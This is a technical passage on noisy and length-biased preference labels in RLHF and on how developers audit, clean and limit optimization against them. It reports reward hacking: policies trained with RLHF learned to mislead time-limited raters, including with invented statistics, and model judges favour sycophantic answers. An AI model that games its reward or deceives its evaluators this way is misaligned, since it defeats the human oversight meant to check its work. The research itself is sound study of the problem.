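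| Audit result | Random errors | Length-biased errors |
|---|---|---|
| Overall error rate | 25% | 25% |
| Agreement between two raters | 62.5% | 70.5% |
| Error rate implied by agreement | 25% | 18% |
| Error rate of a three-person majority | 15.6% | 21.6% |
| Error rate when the better response is longer | 25% | 5% |
| Error rate when the worse response is longer | 25% | 45% |
| Share of labels for the longer response | 50% | 70% |
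| Quality coefficient α | 1.10 | 1.57 |
| Length coefficient β | 0 | 1.37 |
| Expected share choosing the longer of two equally good responses | 50% | 80% |

The biased raters agree with each other more often than the noisy ones do, so a developer who looked only at agreement would keep the wrong dataset. The overall error rate doesn't distinguish the two datasets either, but the developer can tell them apart by counting errors that favor the longer response separately from errors that favor the shorter one.

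In the regression, quality is +1 if response A is better and −1 if B is better, and length is +1 if A is longer and −1 if B is longer. When the better response is also longer, the biased raters choose it 95 percent of the time, so α + β = log(0.95/0.05) = 2.94. When the better response is shorter, they choose it 55 percent of the time, so α − β = log(0.55/0.45) = 0.20. Half the sum of these two log-odds is α, and half the difference is β. For the noisy raters, both log-odds equal log 3, so β is zero. The last row assumes that β stays the same when the responses are equally good, which can be tested on the style-only pairs.

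Adding raters reduces random errors much more than length-biased ones. With panels of eleven, the majority's error rate falls to about 3 percent for random errors but only to 18 percent for length-biased ones. When the worse response is longer, the biased raters still choose correctly 55 percent of the time, so a huge panel would get those pairs right too. If they chose correctly less than half the time, a larger panel would make the majority wrong more often.

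A gap of 40 percentage points is easy to detect with 200 pairs of each kind, but smaller biases require larger samples. A developer needs about 1,200 pairs of each kind to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap of five points around an error rate of 25 percent.

### How large the biases are in human labels

The simplest measurement is how often the label favors the response with more of a given feature. The last column of the next table converts that share into the reward advantage a Bradley–Terry model would assign if its only input were which response has more of the feature.

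| Labels | Feature | Share favouring it | Reward advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT, human raters | Length | 55.7% | 0.23 |
| Stack Exchange, upvotes | Length | 59.6% | 0.39 |
| Chatbot Arena, user votes | Length | 57.1% | 0.29 |
| PRISM, human raters | Length | 57.7% | 0.31 |
| Skywork training sample | List structure | 65.5% | 0.64 |
| Skywork training sample | Jargon | 54.4% | 0.18 |

The WebGPT and Stack Exchange figures come from Singhal and colleagues, whose 2023 experiments used reward models that are now several generations old, but their figures on the labels still compare well with newer ones. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports the Chatbot Arena and PRISM estimates, for which a language model applied a length-preferring principle to more than 96 percent of the pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues measured the last two figures on 2,500 comparisons from the Skywork reward models' training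 data, counting only pairs in which only one response had the feature.

All six shares are modest, and none is adjusted for quality. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) likewise found a consistent but modest length bias in human preferences, and found that length, sentiment and politeness each had only a limited influence. Even a modest bias can account for much of what a reward model learns from difficult data. On WebGPT, Singhal and colleagues' reward model correctly predicted 61.5 percent of held-out labels. Always picking the longer answer would have matched 55.7 percent, an improvement over chance about half as large as the reward model's.

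On the style-only pairs, however, the correlation between having more of a feature and winning the human vote averaged −0.12 across the five features that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested. For the reward model, the average correlation was +0.36. The study's four reward models went against the human majority on an average of 39.4 percent of pairs across the features. Lists were the exception, because people favored them about as much as the reward models did. The preference models chose the list version 89.5 percent of the time.

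Part of the preference for long answers may therefore reflect their content, so people may like padding less than the raw shares suggest. But the study's raters worked under unusually good conditions. Each saw a single comparison, had three to four minutes for it, and had to write a detailed justification. Raters who label hundreds of pairs against a quota may be easier to sway with padding. The result is best read as an estimate for careful raters, and developers would need to run the test on their own raters.

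Evidence on tone is more limited. The 2023 experiment on assertiveness found a clear preference for confident outputs. *Preference learning in shades of gray* found only a slight preference for positive and emotionally supportive responses. In the style-only pairs, people chose the sycophantic version about half the time.

Public votes also include many cases in which people voted against the longer or more heavily formatted response. *BiasReducer* (2026) collected such cases from 140,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons. It kept English, single-turn, non-code pairs in which the losing response was at least 1.3 times as long as the winner and had at least as much Markdown formatting. A reward model that relies heavily on style will do badly on this set. But the selection depends on the human vote, so the set also includes votes in which someone mistakenly chose a worse short answer.

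### Errors and real disagreements in public datasets

Automatic estimates of label noise differ widely between datasets. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied Cleanlab, an open-source tool that looks for labels that conflict with a model's predictions. It flagged 39.0 percent of the samples in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of human judgements on helpfulness and harmlessness, and 47.8 percent in SHP, which takes its preferences from Reddit votes. It flagged 6.1 percent of the samples in UltraFeedback, 3.6 percent in HelpSteer and 1.4 percent in PKU-SafeRLHF.

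The 39 percent is the share of single responses that Pan and colleagues flagged as potentially noisy, not the share of comparisons that raters got wrong. Labelling the winner of a comparison good and the loser bad can itself create apparent errors, because a decent response that lost to an excellent one would look mislabelled even though the rater chose correctly. This may explain part of the difference between datasets, since the three with low figures include ratings of individual responses, whereas HH-RLHF and SHP record comparisons.

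If 39 percent of HH-RLHF labels were flipped at random, even a perfect reward model would match only 61 percent of held-out labels, so any model that reliably does better would rule out that rate. The same reasoning gives a ceiling of 52 percent for SHP. For comparison, the reward model that Singhal and colleagues trained on Stack Exchange answers, whose labels, like SHP's, come from upvotes, reached 70 percent.

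Deleting flagged labels can also increase stylistic bias. Singhal and colleagues found that when a reward model confidently contradicted a training label, it had usually scored the longer response higher where the label favoured the shorter one. A tool relying on such a model would therefore tend to flag labels that counter the length bias, and deleting them would make the dataset more consistent but more biased towards long responses.

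Other flagged labels may reflect real differences in taste. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, distinguishes label noise from preference ambiguity, in which several responses are valid for different users. One reader may want a detailed answer that another finds too long. Repeated labelling can help distinguish noise from ambiguity. If raters often reverse their own choices on a second viewing, the label is unreliable. If they stick to their choices but differ from one another, and experts find no factual reason to prefer either response, the disagreement probably reflects taste. Correcting either side's labels would then replace one legitimate preference with another.

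### Style bias in model judges

Relabelling is even less informative for a model judge than for people, because a model that gives the same answer every time will match its earlier labels perfectly, however biased it is. Comparing the model's labels with those of human experts and testing it on pairs that differ only in style are more useful.

Bharadwaj and colleagues had three commercial models from 2024 and 2025 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro) judge their response pairs. The models chose the sycophantic response roughly 75 to 85 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for people. Their preferences on length and vagueness also differed sharply from people's. These results fit Lambert's rule that model labels are less noisy but more biased than human labels, although all three models are now old.

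Training on a judge's preference labels passes the judge's stylistic biases to the policy. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) compared GPT-4o's preference labels with a rule that always selects the response from the larger model. Training on GPT-4o's labels produced responses about 200 characters longer on average, which the paper attributes to a likely length bias in the judge.

A newer experiment used GPT-5 scores directly as the reward. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAR*, trained two models of about 8 billion parameters on a mixture of mathematics, code, translation and chat. They compared the GPT-5 judge with hand-designed rewards and with their own system, which chooses or writes a reward function for each query. They report that the GPT-5 judge made outputs 30 percent longer than rewards based partly on rules did. Their own table of average lengths shows larger gaps:

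| Reward used in training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 153 | 1,064 |
| GPT-5 judge | 203 | 1,462 |
| RLAR's choice of rewards | 142 | 986 |
| Hand-designed rewards | 77 | 693 |

The GPT-5 judge's outputs were 33 and 37 percent longer than the starting models' outputs, the comparison closest to the reported figure. They were 43 and 48 percent longer than RLAR's and more than twice as long as those from hand-designed rewards. The paper labels these hand-designed scoring rules "Human", but people did not rate the responses, so the experiment does not compare GPT-5 with human raters.

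Some of the added length may have been useful. On GSM8K, a set of school-level math problems, training with the GPT-5 judge raised Llama's accuracy from 60.5 to 72.0 percent. But RLAR reached 73.6 percent with shorter outputs overall, so the added length does not seem necessary for that gain. In chat, where there is no answer key, GPT-5 also graded the results. It gave Qwen 78.3 points out of 100 after training with the GPT-5 judge and 74.8 after training with RLAR. These scores cannot show whether people would prefer the longer answers, because the same judge rewarded length in training.

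## Improving rater conditions and cleaning the labels

Once developers know how noisy and style-biased their labels are, they can intervene while raters judge responses, when combining several votes into one label, when training the reward model, and after the policy has changed. Most of these interventions reduce random error, but few reduce stylistic bias, and some common cleaning methods can increase it.

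### Time, pay and expertise

Raters who cannot finish reading two responses must judge them mostly by appearance, so giving raters more time per comparison is the obvious first measure. The evidence for it is indirect. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026), participants given enough time for a critical-thinking task evaluated relevance, trustworthiness and stance better than those given too little, but they were not choosing between two model responses. The effect was also modest. The reported F statistic implies that time explained about 6 percent of the variation in evaluation scores not explained by the study's other factors.

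Logs of rater response times are a poor substitute for an experiment. *ResponseRank* (2025), which trains reward models on the strength of preferences as well as their direction, found that response time mostly followed text length, with a median correlation of 0.47 within raters. A developer who discarded the fastest labels would therefore lose many comparisons of short responses and could still keep careless judgements of long ones. *JudgmentBench* (2026) found that the advantage of preference judgements over rubric scoring was similar across annotation times and levels of rater experience. This is weak evidence against giving raters more time, because raters may spend longer on harder pairs.

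A fixed time limit also leaves raters less time per word for long responses. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026), people checked model outputs of different lengths for errors, but the study could not separate the effect of length from that of the extra reading. Until someone does, a time limit that grows with response length seems safer than a fixed one.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) report the most informative experiment on hurried raters, although they gave every rater the same time limit for each task. They trained 7-billion-parameter models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. People then judged whether each output was correct, with 3 minutes for a question and 10 for a program. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, so a rater would have had to read more than 1,000 words a minute to finish one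 in time.

| Task and training reward | Rater error rate before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward learned from untimed judgements | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, reward learned from Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

RLHF barely changed how often the outputs were correct, but raters approved them 6 to 14 percentage points more often. Some of the persuasive features were stylistic, such as a more consistent argument, but others were more serious, such as invented statistics.

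One of the two question-answering rewards came from people who had judged without a time limit, yet the policy trained on it misled time-limited raters about as much as the policy trained on quick public votes. So unlimited time alone does not stop a policy from exploiting the reward. This doesn't show that extra time is useless, because the two rewards differed in other ways and all the misled raters had a time limit. When Wen and colleagues removed the errors from the reward by training policies on the correct answers, the policies misled raters far less often and became more accurate.

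*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites an experiment in which even evaluators with unlimited time missed over half of the critical errors in model-written summaries.

Paying raters per example encourages them to cut corners, according to the same survey. Wen and colleagues instead paid $3 for each question judged correctly and $1.50 for each judged incorrectly. Even so, their raters were wrong more than 40 percent of the time before RLHF. The study had no comparison group on flat pay, so this doesn't show whether the bonus helped. Paying for accuracy also requires known answers, which a developer could supply by mixing expert-judged pairs into the raters' work.

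Expert raters judge differently from crowdworkers, but not necessarily better. *Whose Gold?* (2026) compared the two groups on MultiPref, a dataset in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each of 10,461 pairs. The groups often disagreed on individual pairs, but their labels produced the same ranking of the six models. A reward model learns from the individual pairs, so the choice of raters could still affect it. Few datasets allow this comparison. In PRISM, for example, only one participant rated each conversation.

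### Checking tools and instructions about length

Tools help only as far as raters use them well. Wen and colleagues let raters write test cases and run the programs they were judging. In a pilot study, raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. After RLHF, some incorrect programs passed all of the three to five tests a rater had written. The code had also become harder to read, which made raters depend even more on their tests.

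An AI assistant may even make raters worse at checking. In the critical-thinking experiment, participants with enough time scored 44.3 percent on judging trustworthiness without a language model and 34.0 percent when they could use one throughout. Those who had access only early or only late scored in between. A developer who gives raters an assistant might therefore ask them to record their own judgement first.

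A developer could target stylistic bias directly by telling raters to choose the shorter of two equally good responses, or to ignore length unless the extra text is useful. Raters may ignore such an instruction or overcorrect, as some recent reward models did when they penalized correct answers for being long. None of the experiments above varied length instructions, pay or training while measuring the accuracy of preference labels, so a developer has good reason to test these changes.

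The trial can be small. The developer randomly assigns raters to the old or new conditions, gives both groups expert-judged pairs, and measures the gap between each group's error rates when the better response is longer and when it is shorter. If error rates are around 25 percent, detecting a ten-point change in that gap takes about 600 independent labels for each kind of pair under each condition, or 2,400 in all. Detecting a five-point change takes four times as many. If the new conditions lower both error rates equally, they have reduced random noise but not the length bias.

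Developers can also make comparisons easier by having raters compare responses to different prompts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* shows that these responses differ more in quality, on average, than responses to the same prompt. Raters make fewer mistakes when the difference in quality is larger, so this should reduce random errors. It may not reduce stylistic bias, because responses to different prompts can also differ more in length and formatting.

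### What random errors cost

How much a developer should spend on removing random errors depends on how many extra labels would make up for them. Random flips at rate ε multiply the expected update by 1 − 2ε, so reaching the same precision takes about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels, or four times as many at a flip rate of 25 percent.

The factor is exactly 4 only when raters would split evenly without the flips. If they would choose A with probability p, and the flips change this to p̃, the full multiple is

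p̃(1 − p̃) / ((1 − 2ε)² · p(1 − p))

Near-unanimous raters give almost identical labels until flips add variation, so noise costs more on clear-cut pairs:

| Share of labels flipped | Preference of 50–50 | Preference of 70–30 | Preference of 90–10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.2 times | 1.3 times | 1.7 times |
| 10% | 1.6 times | 1.7 times | 2.6 times |
| 25% | 4 times | 4.6 times | 9.3 times |
| 40% | 25 times | 30 times | 68 times |

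At a flip rate of 25 percent, the developer therefore needs at least four times as many labels. The calculation also assumes that labels flip independently and at a known rate. If the developer does not correct for that rate, extra labels make the reward estimates more precise, but the estimates are still too small.

An error rate of 25 percent is plausible. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) cites agreement of about 63 percent between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers, and 72.6 percent among OpenAI's labellers. If everyone made independent errors at the same rate, these figures would imply error rates of 25 and 16 percent.

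The gold-reward experiment by Gao and colleagues gives some idea of the effect of losing three-quarters of the information. Their reward models performed little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Beyond that point, more data raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimization. Using four times as much data helped substantially, but going through the same data four times made no difference. If the fourfold rule carried over to their setting, 8,000 comparisons with a quarter of the labels flipped would be only about as useful as 2,000 clean ones.

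### Repeated labels and majority votes

Majority voting reduces random label errors, but it is rarely the cheapest way to deal with them. When raters err 25 percent of the time, a majority of three errs 15.6 percent of the time. The expected update to the reward model then rises from 50 to 69 percent of its noise-free size. Each pair becomes about 1.9 times as informative (the square of 69/50), but costs three times as much to label. A developer with plenty of unlabelled pairs does better to label three pairs once each and save repeated labels for the audit and test sets.

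Majority voting also exaggerates raters' preferences. In the sleep example, raters chose the long, formatted answer 70 percent of the time. A majority of three would choose it 78 percent of the time, and a majority of eleven 92 percent. A reward model trained on the majority labels would give long answers an advantage of 1.29 with three raters or 2.47 with eleven, compared with 0.85 for single labels. With λ at 1 and a reference policy that writes long answers 20 percent of the time, the best policy would write them 48 percent of the time with three raters or 75 percent with eleven, compared with 37 percent for single labels. Voting also increases the reward differences that reflect real quality, so a developer who adopts it should raise λ or rescale the reward.

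A majority label also erases legitimate disagreement. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that raters' preferences diverged on about 39 percent of the pairs in MultiPref and 24 percent of those in HelpSteer2. Training on every vote keeps this information. If three of four raters choose the same response, the votes support a reward difference of log 3, or about 1.10, while training on the majority label treats the pair as unanimous. Training on every vote does not correct a stylistic preference that most raters share.

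### Filtering, flipping and smoothing suspect labels

Relabelling costs money, so many developers look for bad labels automatically. Much of this work follows the approach of Wang, Zheng and colleagues. They trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, each with the data in a different order, and measured how much higher each model scored the chosen response than the rejected one. For about a quarter of the pairs, the models on average scored the rejected response higher, even though they had been trained on the opposite label.

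GPT-4's choices matched 95.6 percent of the 500 validation labels that the ten models' scores supported most strongly, 54.4 percent of labels with scores near zero, and 16.4 percent of the 500 that the scores contradicted most strongly. New reward models trained only on the lowest-scoring fifth of the training pairs did worse than chance on the validation set, and flipping the labels on those pairs improved the models' performance.

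Flipping labels works well against isolated mistakes but, like deleting flagged labels, can strengthen a bias that the reward models have learned. One pair that the models flagged for flipping was about how to study for a test, and a full paragraph of advice had been labeled the worse response. Flipping that label is probably right, but it also adds one more training example that favors a long answer.

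The length-biased raters from the audit example illustrate this. They err 5 percent of the time when the better response is longer and 45 percent when it is shorter, and each case covers half the pairs. Suppose a reward model has learned only quality and length from their labels. The developer can then flip every label the model contradicts, or only those it contradicts strongly. The lower half of the table repeats the exercise with slightly worse raters, who err 55 percent of the time when the better response is shorter.

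| Errors when the better response is shorter | Labels flipped | Overall error rate | Labels favouring the longer response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | None | 25% | 70% |
| 45% | Strongly contradicted | 22.5% | 72.5% |
| 45% | All contradicted | 0% | 50% |
| 55% | None | 30% | 75% |
| 55% | Strongly contradicted | 27.5% | 77.5% |
| 55% | All contradicted | 50% | 100% |

Flipping only the labels that the model strongly contradicts corrects errors in both cases, but it makes the labels more biased as well as more accurate. The model has high confidence only when the better response is also the longer one, so this method catches errors that favoured short responses and misses those that favoured long ones. Flipping every label the model contradicts repairs the dataset completely if raters were right slightly more than half the time, but makes every label favour the longer response if they were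 right slightly less than half the time. Real reward models are less tidy than this one, but a developer should check the share of labels favouring the longer response before and after any automatic cleaning.

Label smoothing is gentler. Let Δ be the score of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. The usual loss, −log σ(Δ), always falls as Δ grows, which pushes the model towards extreme scores. Smoothing replaces it with

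−(1 − α) · log σ(Δ) − α · log σ(−Δ)

For a single pair, this loss is lowest at Δ = log((1 − α)/α), which is 2.20 when α is 0.1. It also equals the average loss from flipping labels at random with probability α, so smoothing every label does not remove noise. Smoothing stops the reward model from memorizing individual labels and shrinks the reward differences as random flips do, but without their added variance.

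Wang, Zheng and colleagues smoothed only the labels that the ten models contradicted, in a version that also required larger score differences on pairs with stronger preferences. Smoothing also helped on the tenth of the data with the strongest preferences. Reward models trained on those pairs alone quickly fitted them almost perfectly, apparently by learning surface patterns. Smoothing slowed this fitting, so it may give some protection against stylistic shortcuts that the reward model adds by itself, but it cannot remove a preference for style that is present throughout the labels.

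They next optimized policies with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and removed the KL penalty to expose differences between the reward models. With the original labels, KL divergence rose sharply and fluctuated late in training. With flipped or smoothed labels, it rose steadily, and output perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable the text is) stayed stable. In evaluations by GPT-4 Turbo, the improvements were clear on harmful prompts and smaller on 100 ordinary requests for help.

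Training stayed stable in those runs without a KL penalty, but this doesn't establish that clean labels make the penalty unnecessary, because the study had no gold reward to reveal overoptimization. The policies trained on cleaner labels also avoided the late surge in KL divergence, so part of their advantage may have come from staying closer to the initial model.

### Noise-robust training

Newer methods clean the labels during reward-model training. One of them, SelectiveRM, compares each labelled response with the reward model's predictions for responses of similar meaning. It then fits only a chosen fraction of the data, leaving out the labels that disagree most with those predictions. In a synthetic example, fitting 60 percent of the data left out every wrong label. Pan and colleagues, who proposed the method, report that it outperforms earlier ones on several benchmarks.

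Comparing a label with those of similar responses helps find random errors, because a chance mistake is unlikely to recur across them. But a stylistic bias does recur, so if raters overrate most padded answers, their labels agree with one another, and the method discards a careful rater's lower score as an outlier. The developer must also choose how much data to leave out, and automatic noise estimates are an unreliable guide.

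Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, try to reduce both random noise and stylistic bias. An ordinary reward model computes its score from thousands of entangled features. Their model describes each response with non-negative factors, gives each factor a non-negative weight, and adds up the weighted factors. Training favours solutions in which only a few factors are active for any response and only a few carry weight overall. The factors are probability distributions, so the model can also represent uncertainty about inconsistent labels. Duan and colleagues report less overoptimization and better performance on unfamiliar data.

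Their method could well remove shortcuts that a reward model picks up by accident, as happened on WebGPT, where the reward model's scores depended on length far more than the labels did. Bias that comes from the raters is harder to remove. If raters choose as though quality were q + bs, nothing in the labels marks bs as a mistake, and a preference for few factors would keep length because it is simple and widely useful. Training the reward model to ignore length then requires outside information, such as expert judgements or pairs that differ only in style.

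Chance errors do the most damage where the data are sparse. Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, analyse direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on preference labels without a separate reward model, and several related methods. Suppose a dataset covers a good response well and contains a poor one only once. If their rewards differ by 1, the poor response still has a 27 percent chance of winning that comparison, and the policy may then learn to favour it. Rashidinejad and Tian prove that, in a case with three responses and rewards between 0 and 1, these methods have at least about a 10 percent chance of losing 0.15 or more in reward.

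The proof for DPO holds at every positive penalty strength, so penalizing divergence from the reference policy does not prevent the loss. This is a rare formal argument that weaker optimization cannot replace good labels. A second result covers the opposite error, in which the policy stops producing a good response that lost its only comparison. Rashidinejad and Tian propose a more cautious objective and labels that change during training, so that untrustworthy comparisons gradually stop influencing the policy. Their method beat DPO by up to 13.0 points on AlpacaEval 2.0 and 11.5 on Arena-Hard, two benchmarks that use language models as judges. It targets random errors, and those scores do not measure whether it reduces stylistic bias.

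The proof applies when the labelled responses come from a model other than the reference policy, the model that training starts from. This is often the case when developers reuse public datasets. Rashidinejad and Tian note that the proof does not contradict other researchers' proven guarantees for labels on the reference policy's own responses.

### What random flips can show about hurried raters

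Researchers can measure the harm from noisy labels directly by flipping a known share of clean labels, training a reward model on the result and optimizing a policy against it. Coste and colleagues flipped 25 percent of the labels in their tests of reward ensembles. Because a gold model supplies the original labels, the experimenter knows exactly what the noise changed.

An experiment that flips labels at random measures the harm from errors unrelated to the responses, but raters who skim probably rely on length and formatting. A reward model that performs well with 25 percent of its labels flipped at random may perform badly when raters are wrong just as often but usually in favour of the longer response. Random flips are a fair test of a method for averaging out noise, but we can learn almost nothing about b from them.

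Label noise can also look harmless, because it weakens optimization at a fixed λ. In the toy model with b = 0.5, an experimenter who compared clean and noisy labels only at λ = 0.25 would conclude that noise improves the policy. A fair comparison tries several values of λ for each set of labels and compares the best results.

To imitate hurried raters more closely, the experimenter could make the flips depend on style, using the error rates of the length-biased raters in the audit example. One policy would be trained on these labels and another on labels flipped uniformly at 25 percent. Any difference between the two policies would come from the direction of the errors.

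### Fresh labels on the current policy's outputs

Labels also become outdated as the policy starts producing responses unlike those that raters compared. Iterated RLHF updates the labels in rounds, each time collecting new comparisons of the current policy's outputs and refitting the reward model.

Gao and colleagues' prediction that this would reduce extremal but not regressional error comes from the curve they had fitted to single runs. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold reward after reinforcement learning is d(α − β log d). They attribute α partly to regressional error and β mainly to extremal error. Now divide the distance d into k rounds, with a new reward model for each. A round covers d/k and gains (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)). Adding up k of these gives

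d(α − β log d + β log k)

The gain from k rounds of iteration is βd log k, which does not depend on α. At a fixed distance, each new round adds less, from 0.69βd in the second to 0.41βd in the third and 0.29βd in the fourth.

The formula also implies that with more rounds, the developer can optimize further before the gold reward peaks. The peak is at d = k · exp(α/β − 1), where the gold reward equals β times that distance. Four rounds would therefore allow four times the distance, sixteen times the KL divergence and four times the best gold reward of one round. Such growth cannot continue for long. The prediction assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues did not test these assumptions, and they warned that the result must fail once the rounds become too short.

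Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with simulated labels, using a 7-billion-parameter gold model to label responses to 1,000 instructions in each round. The proxy reward models had 70 or 160 million parameters, the policy had 410 million, and the KL penalty was very small. In the most reliable design, they trained each reward model on all the labels so far and restarted the policy from the reference policy each round.

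Overoptimization shrank from round to round. Beyond about 200 nats, the gold reward of the first-round policy fell below zero, while all the fourth-round policies restarted from the reference policy stayed above zero. Most of the benefit came by the third round, and a little overoptimization remained after the fourth.

Some of this improvement came from having more data, since the last reward model had four times as many labels as the first. But Wolf and colleagues also trained reward models on only the newest 1,000 comparisons. These did slightly worse than the model trained on all the labels, but clearly better than the first-round model, which had the same number of labels as they did. Labels on the current policy's outputs are evidently more useful than the same number of old ones.

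The results agree with the formula's direction and with its diminishing returns at a fixed distance, but they do not support steady growth in the best attainable reward. They are also not a clean test of the formula, because each round restarts from the reference policy and so the distances do not accumulate. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from the previous policy, in a version that kept the amount of training data constant, performance was the worst of all. The policy overoptimized early and could not recover, and its average gold reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. But each round ran for 6,000 training steps, and the formula assumes short rounds. Iteration seems to work if the developer either refits the reward model before the policy overoptimizes or restarts from the reference policy each round.

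Wang, Zheng and colleagues looked for a similar benefit without paying for new labels. Before each training step on the old labels, their method adjusts the reward model to spread its scores for the current policy's responses further apart. They report improvements over three to four rounds. But widening the spread adds no information about which response is better, so it cannot correct a reward model that already favours padding.

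Human raters may become less reliable in later rounds of labelling, whereas the gold model in the simulations judges the fourth round as reliably as the first. The raters studied by Wen and colleagues accepted wrong answers to questions about 24 percentage points more often after the model was trained with RLHF, and its outputs were the kind they would have to label in a second round. If raters keep favouring length by the same amount, the reward model will learn q + bs again in every round. If the policy has learned to exploit their haste, b may rise. Fresh labels can still correct the extremes, since a rater who likes a fairly long answer may reject one that runs to 3,000 words. To correct the remaining bias, the developer needs a new expert-judged sample of the current policy's outputs in every round, because an audit of the first round's labels no longer describes the raters' errors.

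## Limiting optimization with KL penalties and early stopping

Cleaner labels still leave some error in the reward, so developers also limit how far they optimize. This keeps the policy away from unfamiliar responses but works less well against stylistic bias, because a policy can change its style a lot while staying close to the reference policy.

### Applying and tuning a limit

In reinforcement learning, developers usually build the KL penalty into the reward. For each response, the training program adds up log(π/π_ref) over the tokens, multiplies the sum by λ and subtracts the result from the proxy reward. The developer can fix λ in advance and compare several runs, or choose a target KL divergence and have the program raise λ when the policy's divergence exceeds the target and lower λ when the divergence is below it. Kwa and colleagues describe using a target as common practice. A target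 is easier to reuse with another reward model than a value of λ, because it does not depend on the scale of the rewards.

Early stopping requires no penalty. The developer saves copies of the policy, called checkpoints, during training and keeps one from before quality began to fall. With best-of-n, the developer limits n.

Even when the KL penalty coefficient λ is zero, PPO discourages each update from moving the policy far from a recent version of itself. Gao and colleagues point out that this also slows the policy's drift from the reference policy.

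### The overoptimization curves

In their gold-reward experiment, Gao and colleagues found that the gold reward R follows a different formula for each method of optimization. With d again the square root of the KL divergence, and R set to zero for the reference policy:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α sets the initial gain, and β sets how quickly further optimization reduces it. Both depend on the optimization method, the reward model and its training data. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula cannot be right very close to the reference policy, because its slope there is infinite.

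The best stopping point is where the slope of R is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β), where the gold reward is α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1), where the gold reward is βd. (A caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum score for best-of-n, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.)

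Gao and colleagues plot the coefficients without listing them, so the values here are illustrative. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25 for best-of-n. The gold reward peaks at 1 when d is 2, which is 4 nats, or about 147 samples per prompt. It returns to zero at 16 nats, which would take about 24 million samples. For reinforcement learning, suppose α is 0.45 and β is 0.15. The gold reward then peaks at 1.11 when d is e², or 7.39, which is 54.6 nats. It returns to zero at 403 nats.

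A developer who stops at f times the best distance gets a fraction f(2 − f) of the maximum gain with best-of-n and f(1 − log f) with reinforcement learning, whatever the values of α and β.

| KL divergence at the stop | Share of best gain, best-of-n | Share of best gain, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the best value | 75% | 85% |
| Half | 91% | 95% |
| The best value | 100% | 100% |
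| Double | 83% | 92% |
| Four times | 0% | 61% |

Stopping at half the best divergence costs less than overshooting to double, so a developer who is unsure should stop early.

The position of the peak depends heavily on the reward model. In the reinforcement learning runs, a larger reward model lowered β while α stayed roughly constant. If β in the example fell from 0.15 to 0.12, the peak would move from 55 to 245 nats and the best gold reward would rise from 1.11 to 1.88. A stopping point that suited one reward model can therefore be badly wrong for its successor. Policy size mattered less. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence when trained against the same reward model, so a developer might save compute by searching for the stopping point with a smaller policy, though two sizes are not much evidence that this would work.

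### A KL penalty as early stopping

Gao and colleagues also ran reinforcement learning with several values of λ, using a policy and a reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. Changing λ did not change the gold reward at a given KL divergence. A larger λ only made the policy settle at a smaller divergence, so they describe its effect as akin to early stopping. They warn that they had seen evidence this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate), so it should not be taken as a general law. Coste and colleagues provide another check by comparing KL coefficients alongside their tests of reward ensembles.

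The penalty increased the proxy reward at a given divergence, as the theory predicts, since the exact solution to the penalized objective has the highest average proxy reward possible for its divergence. But it did not measurably increase the gold reward, so the gap between the two widened. A penalty makes the policy more efficient at raising the proxy reward, including the part that comes from errors in the proxy.

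If the result holds in other settings, the choice between early stopping and a KL penalty is mostly practical. Early stopping saves computation and produces a series of checkpoints to compare. A penalty lets training settle at a stable level, but each new value of λ requires another run.

### How little KL divergence a change of style needs

Suppose a policy raises the share of responses with some stylistic feature from p to s and changes nothing else. The KL divergence is

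s · log(s/p) + (1 − s) · log((1 − s)/(1 − p))

Raising a feature's frequency from 20 to 50 percent takes 0.22 nats of KL divergence, and raising it to 80 percent takes 0.83. If the features are independent, their divergences add up, so a policy could take ten features from 20 percent to nearly 100 percent with about 16 nats. That is less than a third of the 55 nats at the best stopping point in the reinforcement learning example.

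A policy can change style with little KL divergence, partly because a single token can determine the style of a response. If the reference policy opens one answer in five with a heading, always opening with a heading adds 1.6 nats at the first token, and the rest of the answer can follow the reference policy. Better reasoning may require different choices throughout the answer, and a shift of 0.1 nats at each of 200 tokens adds up to 20 nats. Gao and colleagues note more generally that small, well-targeted changes can alter behaviour substantially within a small KL budget, while other changes increase divergence without affecting either the proxy or the gold reward.

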